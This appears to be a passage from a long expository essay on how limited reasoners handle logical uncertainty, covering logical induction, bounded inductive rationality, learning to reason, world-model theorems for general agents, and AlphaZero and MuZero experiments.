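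No one can calculate a general limit on how long the corrections take, either. Suppose we could calculate, for any statement, a day by which its price must exceed 99 cents if it is a theorem, and similar deadlines for 99.9 cents and every price closer to $1. The price of a statement that isn't a theorem settles below $1, so it would eventually miss one of these deadlines. We could then tell whether any statement was a theorem by searching for a proof and a missed deadline at the same time. But no program can do this for theories strong enough to describe computer programs.

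Even a slow reasoner can't have every property we might want. Haim Gaifman proposed in 1964 that a reasoner who has seen all the cases of a true generalisation should become certain of it. For example, the claim that a particular program never finishes has one case for each step, and each case is that the program is still running after that step. Garrabrant and colleagues point out that no computable reasoner can become certain of all such true claims and also have logically consistent beliefs in the limit. Their market's beliefs are consistent in the limit, but it does not always become certain of these claims.

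The program that sets the prices is far too slow to use, and Garrabrant and colleagues call their account "theoretically interesting but ultimately impractical". It tries betting methods one after another without choosing which questions deserve attention. A chess player with two minutes left needs to think about this bishop and not about digits of π, but a logical inductor has no mechanism for setting such priorities. Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues (2017) add in a shorter account, *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience*, that the way the program revises its beliefs is not very transparent. The program therefore doesn't explain how a player arrives at her 80%.

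Good beliefs also don't guarantee good decisions. To maximise reward, an agent has to estimate how much reward each option would bring. But as it becomes certain that it won't choose an option, the market's estimates of what would follow from choosing that option can become arbitrary. Oesterheld and colleagues report that maximising expected reward with a logical inductor's probabilities fails for reasons like this. The agent can avoid the problem by sometimes choosing at random, but they don't think a theory of rationality should require randomness.

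### How much deduction a logical inductor needs

Logical induction assigns probabilities to statements, but formal deduction has a smaller part in it than the name suggests. The traders don't have to prove anything. Proofs only supply the list of established truths that settles their bets.

The list doesn't have to come from proofs. The theorem that suitable prices exist covers any computable process that adds statements to a list, including a computer that runs many programs and reports their outputs. The market would then learn to predict the outputs of some programs from those of others, much as Kosoy's computer-connected learner would. Garrabrant and colleagues note that the statements could also be about the pixels in a webcam image. The only logic still needed is the grammar of "and", "or" and "not", which links the prices of related shares.

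Some programs in game theory cooperate if they can prove, within a fixed budget, that the other program will cooperate too. *Math for AI safety* (2026), a survey for mathematicians, points out that such a program treats a statement that is almost certainly true like one that is almost certainly false if it has proved neither. The survey presents logical induction, which assigns probabilities to statements, as one way to tell them apart.

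### Hypotheses that promise rewards

Oesterheld and colleagues judge an agent by its rewards and do not use probabilities for mathematical statements. In each round, the agent sees a finite set of options, chooses one and estimates its reward. It then receives the reward, a number between 0 and 1, but does not learn what the other options would have given.

The agent has a list of hypotheses to help it choose. For each round, a hypothesis recommends an option and promises a reward, in the sense that it attaches a number to the recommendation. The agent rejects a hypothesis in any round in which the promise exceeds the agent's own estimate. It counts as a boundedly rational inductive agent if it meets two conditions:

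- **No overestimation.** In the long run, its estimates are on average no higher than the rewards it receives.
- **Fair tests.** If it rejects a hypothesis infinitely often, it must have a record of rounds in which it followed the hypothesis's recommendation. In this record, the total of rewards minus promises must fall without limit.

An agent could meet the first condition alone by always expecting nothing. The second condition prevents this, because an agent with very low estimates would repeatedly reject hypotheses whose promises come true.

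Suppose the agent must repeatedly choose between a sure 40 cents and a bet that pays $1 if some digit of π is odd. The digits are too far out for the agent to calculate, but 516 of the first 1,000 digits are odd, which suggests how often the bet will pay.

| Hypothesis | Total promised over 1,000 tests | Total received | Record |
|---|---|---|---|
| Take the sure payment, which will pay 40 cents | $400 | $400 | $0 |
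| Take the bet, which will pay 49 cents on average | $490 | $516 | +$26 |
| Take the bet, which will pay 90 cents on average | $900 | $516 | −$384 |

The agent can keep rejecting the hypothesis that promises 90 cents as long as it still tests it occasionally, but it can't keep rejecting the one that promises 49 cents, because that hypothesis's record doesn't fall without limit. The agent's estimates must therefore rise to at least 49 cents, and since it must not overestimate, its average reward must rise to 49 cents too. This requires betting on the digit at least nine times out of ten. Hypotheses that promise 49.9 cents, 49.99 cents and so on raise that minimum frequency towards 100%.

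If the sure payment is 60 cents, the hypothesis that recommends taking it is always right about the reward. The agent's estimates must then reach 60 cents, and it must take the sure payment almost every time. In both cases the agent behaves as if it gave an odd digit a probability of one half, though it stores no such number.

### An auction among hypotheses

Oesterheld and colleagues show how to build such an agent by holding an auction in every round. Each hypothesis has an account and bids the reward it promises, or its whole balance if that is less. The agent follows the highest bidder and adopts the bid as its estimate. The winner pays its bid and receives the reward, so a hypothesis that promises too much gradually runs out of money.

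The agent should still occasionally test a hypothesis whose account is empty, so every hypothesis also gets an allowance. In one version, the hypothesis in place *i* on the list receives 1/(*n* × *i*²) in round *n*. Each hypothesis's total allowance grows without limit over time, but the amount given to all hypotheses per round shrinks towards zero. The agent's overestimates can't add up to more than the allowances, which total less than 13 over the first 1,000 rounds and less than 24 over the first million. The limit on the average overestimate per round therefore falls from about 0.012 to about 0.00002.

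The agent needs only slightly more computing time than the hypotheses it considers. Oesterheld and colleagues also prove that, except in trivial cases, an agent that fairly considers every hypothesis computable within a given time must itself take slightly longer.

Their other theorems concern average reward in the long run. If a quick method can identify an option that pays at least a certain amount, the agent will earn at least that amount on average. The agent will also earn at least the average payment of any option whose payments look random to anyone with the agent's computing power, as the digits of π might.

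### Why the theory does not use ordinary regret

Unlike the regret that Kosoy usually starts with, the agent's standard involves no claim about what other options would have yielded. In one of Oesterheld and colleagues' examples, an agent can take a sure ½ or an option that is worth 1 if the agent's own program chooses the sure ½ and 0 otherwise. If a logically omniscient agent knows that it will take the ½, it also knows that the other option is worth 1 and should take that instead. But if it does, that option is worth 0, and it should have taken the ½.

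Over 100 rounds, an agent that always takes the ½ earns 50. By the usual measure its regret is also 50, because the other option would have paid 1 in every round. But no agent that chooses without randomness could have earned that 1, because the option pays 0 whenever such an agent takes it. The agent in the auction tests the option, finds that it pays 0 and settles on the ½. An agent with a source of randomness can reduce its regret, but Oesterheld and colleagues object that reducing regret sometimes means earning less.

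Demski had been looking for a more suitable kind of regret. This theory compares results with promises instead of with untaken options.

### Games between agents that test promises

The same feature changes how two such agents can play against each other. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that two of their agents can settle into play arbitrarily close to any pattern that gives each more than it could guarantee itself by a fixed choice. In the earlier prisoner's dilemma, always defecting guarantees a player at least 1 point, so the agents can settle arbitrarily close to constant cooperation, which gives each 3 points.

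This is surprising because each agent cares only about the current round, so it has no reason to protect its reputation. Many standard learners, including those that minimise regret, end up defecting. Cooperation can last if both agents test defection in the same rounds, because each then earns only 1 point per test. A hypothesis that predicts 4 points for defecting is wrong every time it is tested, and one that predicts 2 is rejected because cooperation earns 3. Neither agent ever defects while the other cooperates, so neither learns what that would earn.

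The theorem shows that such agents can cooperate but doesn't guarantee that they will. If they test defection in different rounds, each finds that it earns 5 points. In the long run, the theory guarantees a player only the 1 point she could have secured alone. The theorem therefore gives some support to Demski's idea that agents may cooperate without an ordinary repeated relationship, but much depends on the timing of their tests.

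### What this does to the claim that agents need logic

An agent can bet sensibly on digits of π without assigning probabilities to mathematical statements or proving theorems. This counts against the claim that dealing with logical uncertainty requires a theory of logical beliefs and supports Kosoy's view that one should start with reward.

Logic can still be useful under this theory, because a hypothesis can be any program that runs within a time limit. One program might search for proofs, and another might play through imagined games before it recommends a move. If these programs earn more than the others, the agent will come to rely on them. The theory leaves any use of logic to the hypotheses, just as a model-free learner can leave prediction to its strategies.

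The woman with the counters needed 60 checks and no games, but an agent that relies on reward may need a huge number of games. Suppose the agent plays the counter game repeatedly, and the first hypothesis on its list reliably wins half the games. The tenth hypothesis is to leave a multiple of four, which wins whenever the pile allows it. The agent tests this hypothesis only once its accumulated allowance exceeds the ½ that the first one promises. With an allowance of 1/(100 × *n*) in round *n*, this takes about 3 × 10²¹ games. An allowance that shrinks with the square root of *n* would reduce this to fewer than 700 games, but the agent could then overestimate its rewards by about 0.1 per round over the first 1,000 rounds.

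The definition doesn't require rewards to come from the world. The agent could set itself imagined counter games and score them by calculation, so it would need fewer real ones. But the theorems wouldn't then guarantee that methods that do well in imagined games also do well in real ones. Demski's argument has the same gap.

### Answering questions from examples

An agent without logical omniscience can also use experience to avoid difficult deductions. In *Learning to Reason*, Khardon and Roth (1994) asked whether an agent that can't reason fast enough from a description of the world could do better by learning directly from the world what it needs to answer the questions it will face.

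In this setting, the world consists of yes-or-no facts, and only some combinations of them are possible. The learner first spends some time seeing examples from the world and getting corrections. Afterwards it must answer questions of the form "Is this statement true in every possible situation?" It is judged only on its answers, so it can store what it has learned in any form and doesn't have to write down the rules of the world.

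For example, suppose a chess club has 20 members. Every evening, at least one of the two keyholders, Ann and Ben, comes, and anyone else may come or stay away. This allows 786,432 attendance lists, but a learner needs to remember only two of them, Ann alone and Ben alone, to answer questions like "Is the club always attended by at least one of Ann, Carl and Dora?" The answer is no, because none of the three is there when Ben is alone. For any group that includes both Ann and Ben, the answer is yes, because one of them is there every evening, no matter who else comes.

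Questions that also mention who stays away require a longer list of situations. *AI Reasoning Systems* (2018) restates the conditions under which one of Khardon and Roth's methods still works. If there are *n* facts, we must be able to summarise the possible situations as a list of alternatives whose length grows only as a power of *n*. A question may combine many conditions, but each may mention at most log *n* facts, or about ten if there are 1,000. The learner also needs a source of examples, someone to check its picture of the world and someone to correct its wrong answers with counterexamples. It can then learn to answer all such questions correctly, and the learning time grows only as a power of *n*.

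*Learning implicitly in reasoning in PAC-Semantics* (2012) explains why this was striking. Answering the questions is NP-hard in general, and nobody knew an efficient way to learn a full description of such a world from random examples. Yet an efficient system could both learn and answer the questions, because the learner needs only enough knowledge for a limited range of questions and gets it in a convenient form.

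Khardon and Roth deliberately avoided theorem proving. Their learner answers logical questions by checking them against remembered situations, so it doesn't need formal deduction or probabilities for statements. It uses physical samples to save computation, like the beginner who buys a book of annotated games. The woman on the train has the rules but no examples, so she uses computation to make up for the missing samples.

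### Proofs that start from learned rules

A later paper, *Learning implicitly in reasoning in PAC-Semantics*, reintroduces theorem proving so that a learner can combine rules it has been told with examples it has seen. It also allows rules that hold only most of the time. The learner still doesn't write out everything it has learned, a step that *Learnability with PAC Semantics for Multi-agent Beliefs* (2023) describes as intractable.

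The learner in *Query-Driven Learning for Lifted Reasoning* (Ge and Juba, 2026) goes further and produces an explicit proof. It starts with a question, some stated rules and a set of incomplete observations, and looks for a proof that uses the stated rules together with extra rules that no observation has contradicted. Anyone can check the steps and see which premises rest on evidence alone. The proofs cover general statements, such as "everyone who comes to the club signs the book", without going through the members one at a time.

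The learner may not see every exception, and if it can never see any, no number of evenings is enough. Suppose it must be 95% sure that everyone signs the book on at least 95% of evenings. If it sees everything that happens, 60 evenings without an exception are enough. If it would notice only one in ten of the evenings with an exception, it needs about 600. Ge and Juba prove that no method could manage with fewer than about 230 in this case.

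Finding a whole proof takes many more examples. Their bound on the number grows as *N*^(*s* − 1) × log *N*, where *N* is the number of basic statements the search may use and *s* is the number of lines one must keep in mind at once to check the proof. With 100 basic statements, three lines and the same chance of missing exceptions, the bound is about nine million examples, ignoring constant factors. This is an upper limit, so a real task might need fewer, but it guarantees nothing for an agent that has seen only a few examples.

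### Learning from few physical samples

The theories differ in where their feedback comes from, and this decides what they can offer an agent with little experience.

| Theory | Feedback | Guarantee | Logic it needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logical induction | Established truths, such as proofs or the outputs of programs | In the limit, no quick trader can exploit its probabilities | Probabilities for statements |
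| Bounded inductive rationality | Rewards from its own decisions | In the limit, it earns at least what quick and reliable methods earn | None, though its hypotheses may use some |
| Learning to reason | Examples of the world and corrections | After a limited time, it answers a restricted range of questions correctly | Logical questions, and proofs in some later versions |

Only logical induction lets an agent learn a great deal without physical samples, because its feedback can come entirely from calculation. Such an agent could in principle learn about chess from the rules, as the woman on the train did. But logical induction's guarantee is about the agent's beliefs, and it doesn't limit how many games the agent would lose.

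Bounded inductive rationality concerns earning reward, but each test of a hypothesis normally uses up a real decision, and the theory sets no limit on how many tests the agent will need. Oesterheld and colleagues explain that this is partly unavoidable because no theory could specify the best way to use ten hours of computing on every possible problem. They therefore settle for an agent that eventually learns to do well.

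Learning to reason avoids that objection by restricting the questions, so it can guarantee results after a definite amount of work. But its samples come from the world, and its theorems don't show how extra hours of thought could replace some of them. A theorem that fits Demski's agent would have to count games and calculations separately and show that the agent needs fewer games when it calculates more. Kosoy's proposed guarantee for a learner with a computer has this form, and it would probably also have to restrict the kinds of patterns the learner can discover.

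## Is a model, or a logic, necessary for a capable agent?

The theorems about limited reasoners describe agents that could exist, but they don't show that a capable agent has to work that way. AI researchers have argued since the 1950s about what a capable agent must contain.

### The dispute over logic-based AI

John McCarthy, a founder of the field, wanted to build intelligence on formal deduction. In *Programs with Common Sense* (1959), he proposed a program called the advice taker, which would hold facts and goals as sentences in a formal language and deduce what followed from them. It would carry out any instruction it deduced. A person could then improve the program by telling it something, without knowing how it worked.

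McCarthy thought a program could learn only what it could also be told. Arthur Samuel's checkers program improved by adjusting the weights it gave to features of a position. But McCarthy knew of no scheme that would let such a program discover an abstract principle, such as the opposition in checkers, and he thought language was the only known way to express one.

McCarthy defined a program as having common sense if it automatically deduced a wide enough range of *immediate* consequences from what it knew, so he did not require logical omniscience. He also wanted the machine to recognise partial success, because on hard problems clear successes and failures come too rarely to learn from. Demski later gave much the same reason for learning from predictions and calculations.

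Drew McDermott had worked in this tradition but withdrew his support in *A Critique of Pure Reason* (1987). The tradition's followers hoped to write down everyday knowledge as axioms before deciding how a program would use it. McDermott argued that this makes sense only if much of everyday thinking is deduction, and he had come to believe that it is not. Someone who sees an empty soda cup and concludes that somebody drank the soda is guessing at the cause, because the soda might have been spilled. Doyle largely agreed in *Logic, Rationality, and Rational Psychology* (1987).

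McCarthy answered an early version of this question in his *Notes on McDermott's Critique of Pure Reason* (1986). He granted that the inference about the cup involves more than deduction, but insisted that deduction is essential to it. He thought a planner with a model of the situation does something very like proving that the plan will work, while deciding whether the model fits the world also takes other kinds of thinking. The rules of chess are a perfect model of the board, so by this argument deduction should matter more in chess than in most of life.

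The roboticist Rodney Brooks went further than McDermott and questioned the need for a model. He argued in 1991 that the world is its own best model, since a robot that can look again doesn't have to store a description of what it saw. One robot from his laboratory wandered through offices collecting empty soda cans, guided by layers of simple reactions. *Intelligence without Representation*, a later historical study that shares its title with one of his papers, quotes his remark that critics often took him to reject internal representation altogether. He mainly objected to the kind of model that traditional AI researchers took for granted, with an entry for every object that the system identifies and tracks over time.

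### Recovering a model from an agent's choices

Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) settled part of this dispute in *General agents contain world models*. They proved that if an agent can reach many different multi-step goals almost as reliably as possible, its choices contain enough information to reconstruct how its environment works.

"World model" has no fixed meaning. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (Zhu, 2026) lists uses that range from video generators to learned simulators, and notes that even a rule for choosing actions can count as containing a model implicitly. Richens and colleagues use a narrow definition. They assume an environment with a finite number of states, where the agent always sees which state it is in and can get from any state to any other. *P* is the probability that a certain action in a certain state leads to a certain next state, and these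 probabilities never change. Their world model is a table of estimates of these probabilities, each with a known maximum error.

A goal is a list of sub-goals to reach in order, or a choice between several such lists. Its depth is the number of sub-goals in the longest list. The agent has a failure rate *d* for goals up to depth *n* if its chance of reaching each of them is at least (1 − *d*) times the best possible chance. With *d* = 0.1, for example, it must reach a goal at least 54% of the time if the best possible agent would reach it 60% of the time.

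The proof uses either-or goals. Suppose we want to know how often the man at the chess club accepts a gambit, which is an offer of a pawn in the opening. A player who knows him well won't tell us, but she will pursue any goal we set. We give her a goal that she can reach in two ways:

- She orders tea, offers the gambit in ten games, and he accepts at most *k* times.
- She orders coffee, offers the gambit in ten games, and he accepts more than *k* times.

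She can't influence his replies, so she can only order the drink that goes with the likelier result. If he accepts 30% of the time, her chances are as follows.

| *k* | Chance of success with tea | Chance of success with coffee | Better order |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3% | 97% | coffee |
| 1 | 15% | 85% | coffee |
| 2 | 38% | 62% | coffee |
| 3 | 65% | 35% | tea |
| 4 | 85% | 15% | tea |

We raise *k* one step at a time, and she switches from coffee to tea at 3. If she always makes the better choice, the man must accept between about 26% and 35% of the time. If her failure rate is 0.5, she may order the wrong drink at 2 or 3 but not at 1 or 4, so the switch comes somewhere from 2 to 4 and our estimate is between 20% and 40%.

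More games give a better estimate. Each attempt uses two sub-goals, one for offering the gambit and one for his reply, and the drink uses one more, so a depth of *n* allows (*n* − 1)/2 attempts. Richens and colleagues prove that the error is at most

√(2*P*(1 − *P*) / ((*n* − 1)(1 − *d*))).

This is the standard deviation of the share of successes in that many attempts, divided by √(1 − *d*). The table shows the limit when *P* is 0.5.

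| Depth | Attempts | Maximum error if *d* = 0.1 | Maximum error if *d* = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 101 | 50 | 0.075 | 0.22 |
| 1,001 | 500 | 0.024 | 0.071 |
| 10,001 | 5,000 | 0.0075 | 0.022 |

An agent that can pursue very long goals must therefore contain an accurate model, even if it succeeds only a tenth as often as the best possible agent. But it may know little about rare events. If *P* is 0.01, the maximum error at a depth of 101 and a failure rate of 0.1 is about 0.015, which is larger than *P* itself, so the agent need not know whether the event ever happens. If *P* is exactly 0 or 1, the formula gives an error of zero.

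The proof requires only a small set of these either-or goals, but the agent must do well at every one. To test what happens when it doesn't, Richens and colleagues trained agents on random experience in an artificial environment with 20 states and five actions. All the agents failed completely at some goals, but a simplified version of the method still recovered the probabilities with a small average error, which shrank roughly in inverse proportion to the square root of the depth.

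Older theorems that seemed to show something similar prove less. Richens and colleagues point out that the "good regulator" theorem of 1970, which supposedly proved that anything that controls a system well must be a model of it, shows only that the controller responds to each state in a fixed way. A controller that responded identically to every state would qualify. Savage's axioms let us attribute beliefs to anyone who chooses consistently, but those beliefs may be wrong. The new theorem recovers the true probabilities because it assumes that the agent succeeds.

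### Immediate goals, random choices and hidden states

The theorem doesn't apply to an agent whose goals must all come true immediately after its next action. Suppose the player can choose between two gambits and only ever wants the man to accept the one she is about to offer. She only needs to know which one he accepts more often. She would make the same choice whether he accepted them 60% and 30% of the time or 10% and 5%, so her choices don't reveal the probabilities. Richens and colleagues prove that even an agent that is perfect at such goals need not contain any information that limits the value of any single probability.

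Cifuentes (2026), in *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*, asked whether an agent could also avoid revealing a model by acting at random. It can if its failure rate is high enough. A player who tosses a coin to choose between tea and coffee succeeds half the time whatever *k* is. That is always at least half the best possible chance, yet her orders reveal nothing. But Cifuentes proved that for failure rates below 0.5, the agent's probabilities of choosing each option still reveal the model, though less precisely. With 50 attempts, *P* = 0.5 and *d* = 0.1, the maximum error rises from 0.075 to about 0.12.

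He also simplified the goals. "At most three acceptances in ten games" covers 176 different sequences of replies, and with 50 games the two options together cover about 10¹⁵. Cifuentes needs goals with only two sequences, such as the man accepting the next gambit or refusing the next three. At an acceptance rate of 30%, the probability of three refusals in a row is 34%, and of four, 24%. The best player therefore prefers three refusals to one acceptance, but one acceptance to four refusals. These two choices alone show that the acceptance rate is between 27.6% and 31.8%.

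Cifuentes's theorem for random agents still holds if the agent can't see which state it is in, even if all the states look the same. The goals have no deadline, so an agent that moves at random will eventually make the required attempts without noticing. It only has to make the right first choice, which requires knowing which result is more likely. Cifuentes calls this counterintuitive and explains that it depends on stating the goals in terms of the hidden states. If the goals concerned only what the agent could observe, it might not need to know the probabilities. He suspects that the result might also fail if success counted for less the longer it took.

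These theorems are compatible with part of Brooks's case. A robot that only reacts to what is in front of it can do without a model, but one that reliably reaches many kinds of distant goals must have a model's information in some form. Richens and colleagues stress that they have not shown that such a robot uses a model to plan. Their theorem covers an agent that already does well when it receives a goal, so a robot that starts out ignorant and learns as it acts can also do without a model at first.

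The proof gives McCarthy's view less support. Its goals are formulas in a temporal logic, with operators for "next" and "eventually", and the agent has to respond to them correctly. But the proof doesn't require the agent to store its knowledge as sentences or to deduce anything from them.

### What a model saves

A finished agent may need a model even if having one doesn't help it learn. Sun and colleagues, whose theorem showed an exponential advantage for model-based learners, note that this advantage almost disappears when a learner can keep a separate record for every situation. The advantage appears when there are too many situations to list but the rules are short. In the environments they use for the proof, each situation has *H* variables with four possible values each, and each variable depends on only one variable from the step before. With 40 variables there are about 10²⁴ situations,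 but the rules fit on a few pages.

A learner without a model tries to estimate directly how much reward each situation will lead to. *On Representation Complexity of Model-based and Model-free Reinforcement Learning* (Zhu, Huang and Russell, 2023) gives one explanation of why this can be hard. In the paper's simplest example, the agent faces a row of coins and may turn over any two at a time. It earns a reward when every coin shows tails. Each move changes the number of heads by two or leaves it the same, so the agent can succeed only if it starts with an even number of heads.

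Zhu and colleagues compare the rules with these estimates by asking how large a circuit must be to compute each one. The circuits consist of simple logical gates and must finish in a fixed number of stages, however long the row is. A small circuit can compute the effect of a move. But a classic theorem shows that a circuit of this kind can tell odd from even only if its size grows exponentially with the number of coins, so the value of a position is much harder to compute than the rules. They prove the same for nearly all members of a broader family of environments. In simulations of moving robots, they also found that neural networks approximated the rules more accurately than the values.

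An agent in the example plays perfectly if it turns over two heads whenever it can, without ever knowing whether the number of heads is odd or even, so the example doesn't show that good play is complicated. The theorem's circuits are also weaker than neural networks, whose units can add up their inputs. A small network with few layers can tell odd from even, and a program that looks at one coin at a time needs only a single bit of memory to do so. The theorem shows that a few extra steps of calculation can replace an enormous circuit, but it doesn't show that an agent needs the result of that calculation.

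### What the recovered model contains in chess

In chess, the model that Richens and colleagues would recover is the rules. Each move has a definite effect on the board, so every probability is 0 or 1 and the recovery is exact. If we count the opponent as part of the environment, the model also includes how often they accept a gambit. It doesn't include which positions are winning. Before she started thinking about knights, the woman on the train already knew everything in this model except facts about particular opponents. The theorem therefore supports what Demski said about prediction (his task B), but not yet what he said about calculation (his task C).

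We can adapt the method to goals that depend on a calculation. Suppose a player can order tea and then try to win the counter game, moving first against a perfect opponent, or order coffee and try to win a coin toss. If the pile is winning, tea gives her a certain win and coffee gives her a 50% chance. If the pile is losing, tea gives her no chance and coffee still gives her 50%. A player with a failure rate below 0.5 must therefore order tea for every winning pile and coffee for every losing one, so her orders reveal the results of the 60 checks.

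This is less impressive than it sounds, because we assumed that she does well at these goals, which she can't do without having the results in some form. She might have worked them out, or a friend might have told her to leave multiples of four. In the original proof, too, a player has to get some arithmetic right to choose between at most 23 acceptances in 50 games and more than 23. Cifuentes remarks that in his version for hidden states, this arithmetic is the only thing the agent must understand. The proof shows what follows if the agent gets the arithmetic right, but not how the agent does so.

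### A table with every answer

An agent could also get everything right by looking up each answer. In 1981 the philosopher Ned Block imagined a machine that holds a conversation by finding each reply in a list of all sensible conversations of a certain length. The machine would talk like an intelligent person, but Block thought it obviously had no intelligence of its own. The equivalent for chess is a table with a best move for every position.

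Such a table would have about 4.8 × 10⁴⁴ entries. At one byte per entry and one carbon atom per bit, it would weigh about a thousandth as much as the Moon. The world's total data storage is roughly 10²² bytes, and the table would need more than 10²² times as much.

But a table that only has to play well from the opening position can leave out every position that its own moves avoid. If both players have 30 possible moves on every turn, fixing one player's moves reduces the number of possible games to its square root. If the number of positions shrank in the same way, which is only a rough guess, one side would need about 2 × 10²² entries, roughly as many as all the world's data storage can hold. Programmers have already built smaller tables that give the result of every chess position with up to seven pieces. These cover more than 400 trillion positions and are compressed into less than 20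 terabytes. A program that consults them plays these endings perfectly without looking ahead.

Limited memory constrains an agent much more when it has to pursue many goals. In Richens and colleagues' small environment, with 20 states and five actions, Cifuentes's formula gives about 2¹⁰⁰⁰ two-sequence goals of depth five. No physical table could hold an entry for each. The rules of the same environment take only 2,000 probabilities, and a planning program could use them to work out what to do for any of those goals. A general agent of realistic size must therefore use something more compact than a list. But the goals needed for the proof are few enough to list, so an agent could contain the model without being general in any wider sense.

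An agent that can't store a full table might still act well without reasoning if the table can be compressed. "Leave a multiple of four" compresses the table for the counter game into five words, and a player can follow it without calculating any lines. If good chess had an equally compact form, a small agent could play well in the same way. Allender, Arora and colleagues (2002) proved that such compression is not always possible, assuming a standard conjecture about what small circuits can compute. They constructed environments with short rules in which no compact formula or circuit gives the best actions, or even actions that come anywhere near the best.

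A small circuit can carry out any fast calculation, so fast calculation doesn't help in these environments either, but long calculation can. A program can work out the best action with little memory by trying possibilities one after another and storing only the line it is examining. In such an environment, an agent with a small memory has to calculate at length to do well. But this calculation is only search, and the agent need not learn anything from it.

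The table also doesn't count against the claim that somebody has to calculate before an agent can play well, because filling it in would take far more calculation than any player does at the board.

### What a theorem about reasoning would have to show

A theorem that did for calculation what Richens and colleagues did for prediction would have to close off the other ways in which an agent can come to do well:

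- **Stored answers.** The agent must face an environment selected at random from more possibilities than its memory could cover, so that its designer can't put the answers in beforehand.
- **Experience.** The agent must get enough physical samples to learn the rules, but too few to learn good actions directly.
- **Search during play.** Each decision must come too quickly for the agent to work out the answer from scratch.

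The theorem would then have to prove that any agent still earning nearly the best possible reward has calculated between decisions and kept some of the results.

The puzzles that Blanc and colleagues used to compare data with computing time suggest a simple case. An agent learns the conditions of a secret puzzle from one example. It then has a free day, after which it must answer questions about the solution at one per second. With 40 yes-or-no variables there are about 10¹² combinations, so a program that tries a billion per second needs up to 18 minutes. That is too long for a one-second answer but fits easily within the day. If the puzzle has 170 conditions on three variables each, there are more than 10⁵⁰⁰ possible puzzles, too many to store a solution for each. An agent that answers correctly must have solved the puzzle during its free day and remembered the solution.

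Cleverer programs solve puzzles of this size in far less than a second, so a real theorem would have to be about much larger puzzles. It would also have to assume that no program of modest size can solve those puzzles quickly, whatever its designer has stored in it, which is a strong form of the usual conjecture. With that assumption, the argument looks provable.

But it would show only that the agent has to remember the result of one calculation. Demski's agent also gets better at calculations it hasn't done yet. To cover this, the puzzles would have to come in a series that shares some hidden structure. An agent could discover that structure by solving the early puzzles, and would need it to solve the later ones in time. Kosoy's conjectured guarantee for a learner with a computer describes what such an agent could achieve. A theorem about necessity would also have to show that no agent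 could do as well without learning from its calculations.

Even this theorem would not show that a capable agent needs formal deduction. An agent can solve puzzles by trying combinations and notice their common structure by comparing the solutions, much as LEX generalised from the steps that had worked.

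## Experiments that start from the rules of a game

If a program becomes strong at chess without seeing anyone else's games or getting advice about good play, its strength must come from calculation. Experimenters can create these conditions by giving a program only the rules, and then measure how well it learns to play with the computing time it has.

### Forty-four million imagined games

The best-known experiment of this kind is AlphaZero. Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017), in *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*, gave it the rules of chess and no human games. The program has two parts. A neural network looks at a position and estimates which moves are promising and how the game will end. A search program uses the rules to follow lines of play, and the network's estimates to decide which lines deserve attention. They improve together:

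1. The network starts with random settings, so its estimates are worthless.
2. AlphaZero plays both sides of a game. Before each move it runs 800 simulations, each of which follows one line of play from the current position.
3. The search usually finds better moves than the network would have picked alone. Training adjusts the network so that its first impression of a position comes closer to what the search preferred, and its forecast comes closer to how the game actually ended.
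4. The improved network guides the searches in later games.

AlphaZero played 44 million games of chess in nine hours, using more than 5,000 specialised chips. A person who played one game an hour, day and night, would need about 5,000 years to play that many. After four hours AlphaZero was stronger than Stockfish, the 2016 computer chess champion. In a match of 100 games, the finished program won 28, drew 72 and lost none. It examined 80,000 positions per second and Stockfish examined 70 million, so AlphaZero won by choosing and judging positions better.

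All 44 million games were hypothetical computations, because the rules alone determined the outcome of each line of play. AlphaZero therefore fits Demski's claim that thinking time should limit how well an agent plays when it knows the rules. But its designers had it practise by playing whole games against itself, so it doesn't meet Gallagher's condition that an agent should find its own practice cases.

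AlphaZero also searches before every move, so we can't tell from its results alone how much it has learned. To find out, Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024), in *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, took the search away in a tournament that included AlphaZero and Leela Chess Zero, an open-source program built on the same ideas. The ratings below use the Elo scale, on which a player rated 400 points above an opponent can expect to score about 91% of the available game points.

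| Program | Network's preferred move, no search | Network's judgement of positions, no search | With 400 simulations per move |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaZero | 1,777 | 1,992 | 2,470 |
| Leela Chess Zero | 2,292 | 2,418 | 2,858 |

With search, AlphaZero's expected score against its own network playing without search is about 94% of the points. The network alone still solved 82% of 10,000 chess puzzles. *Disentangling generalization and memorization in large language models using chess* (2026) uses a player that picks legal moves at random to represent someone who knows only the rules. AlphaZero's network began at about that level, so it must have retained a great deal of what its searches found. It learned from these computations without proving anything.

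### When the program must learn the rules too

AlphaZero's search used the rules to work out the position after each move, list the legal moves and recognise the end of a game. Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues (2019), in *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model*, removed all three uses from the search in its successor, MuZero. The environment still provides the legal moves for the current position, but to look further ahead, MuZero relies on a network that has learned the effects of moves. The network has to predict good moves, rewards and results correctly, but it doesn't have to reproduce the board.

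MuZero matched AlphaZero at chess and shogi and slightly exceeded it at Go. A game that MuZero plays against itself is partly a physical sample, because MuZero learns from it which moves the environment allows and how games end, and it couldn't have calculated either. The same game would be pure calculation for AlphaZero, which is given the rules.

An experiment with the video game *Ms. Pac-Man* comes closer to isolating what a program learns from its calculations. Schrittwieser's team trained several copies of MuZero with different amounts of search per move, then tested them all with 50 simulations per move. The copies that had searched more during training improved faster. Since they all searched equally in the test, the difference came from what they had learned. But part of the difference may have come from better experience, because a copy that searches more also plays better games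 to learn from.

The team also built a version that searches its old games again with its latest network. It trained on 200 million frames of each of 57 video games, or about 39 days of continuous play per game. Its median score was 731% on a scale where 100% is the level of a human tester. The best model-free program with the same amount of experience reached 431%. The programs differed in other ways too, so we can't credit the whole gap to the extra search.

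In Go, MuZero kept improving with up to 100 times as much search time per move as it had in training. In the video games, its results levelled off at about 100 simulations per move. Schrittwieser and colleagues suspect that its learned model was less accurate for those games than for Go.

### How much search training can replace

An agent can play better by training more beforehand or by searching more before each move. In *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games*, Jones (2021) measured how much of one replaces the other in Hex, a game in which two players place tokens on a board and the first to connect their own two sides wins. He trained about 200 networks by AlphaZero's method on boards of different sizes. On the 9×9 board, he then varied how many positions the programs examined before each move, from one to 512. With ten times as much training, a program needed only about one-fifteenth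 of the search to reach the same playing strength.

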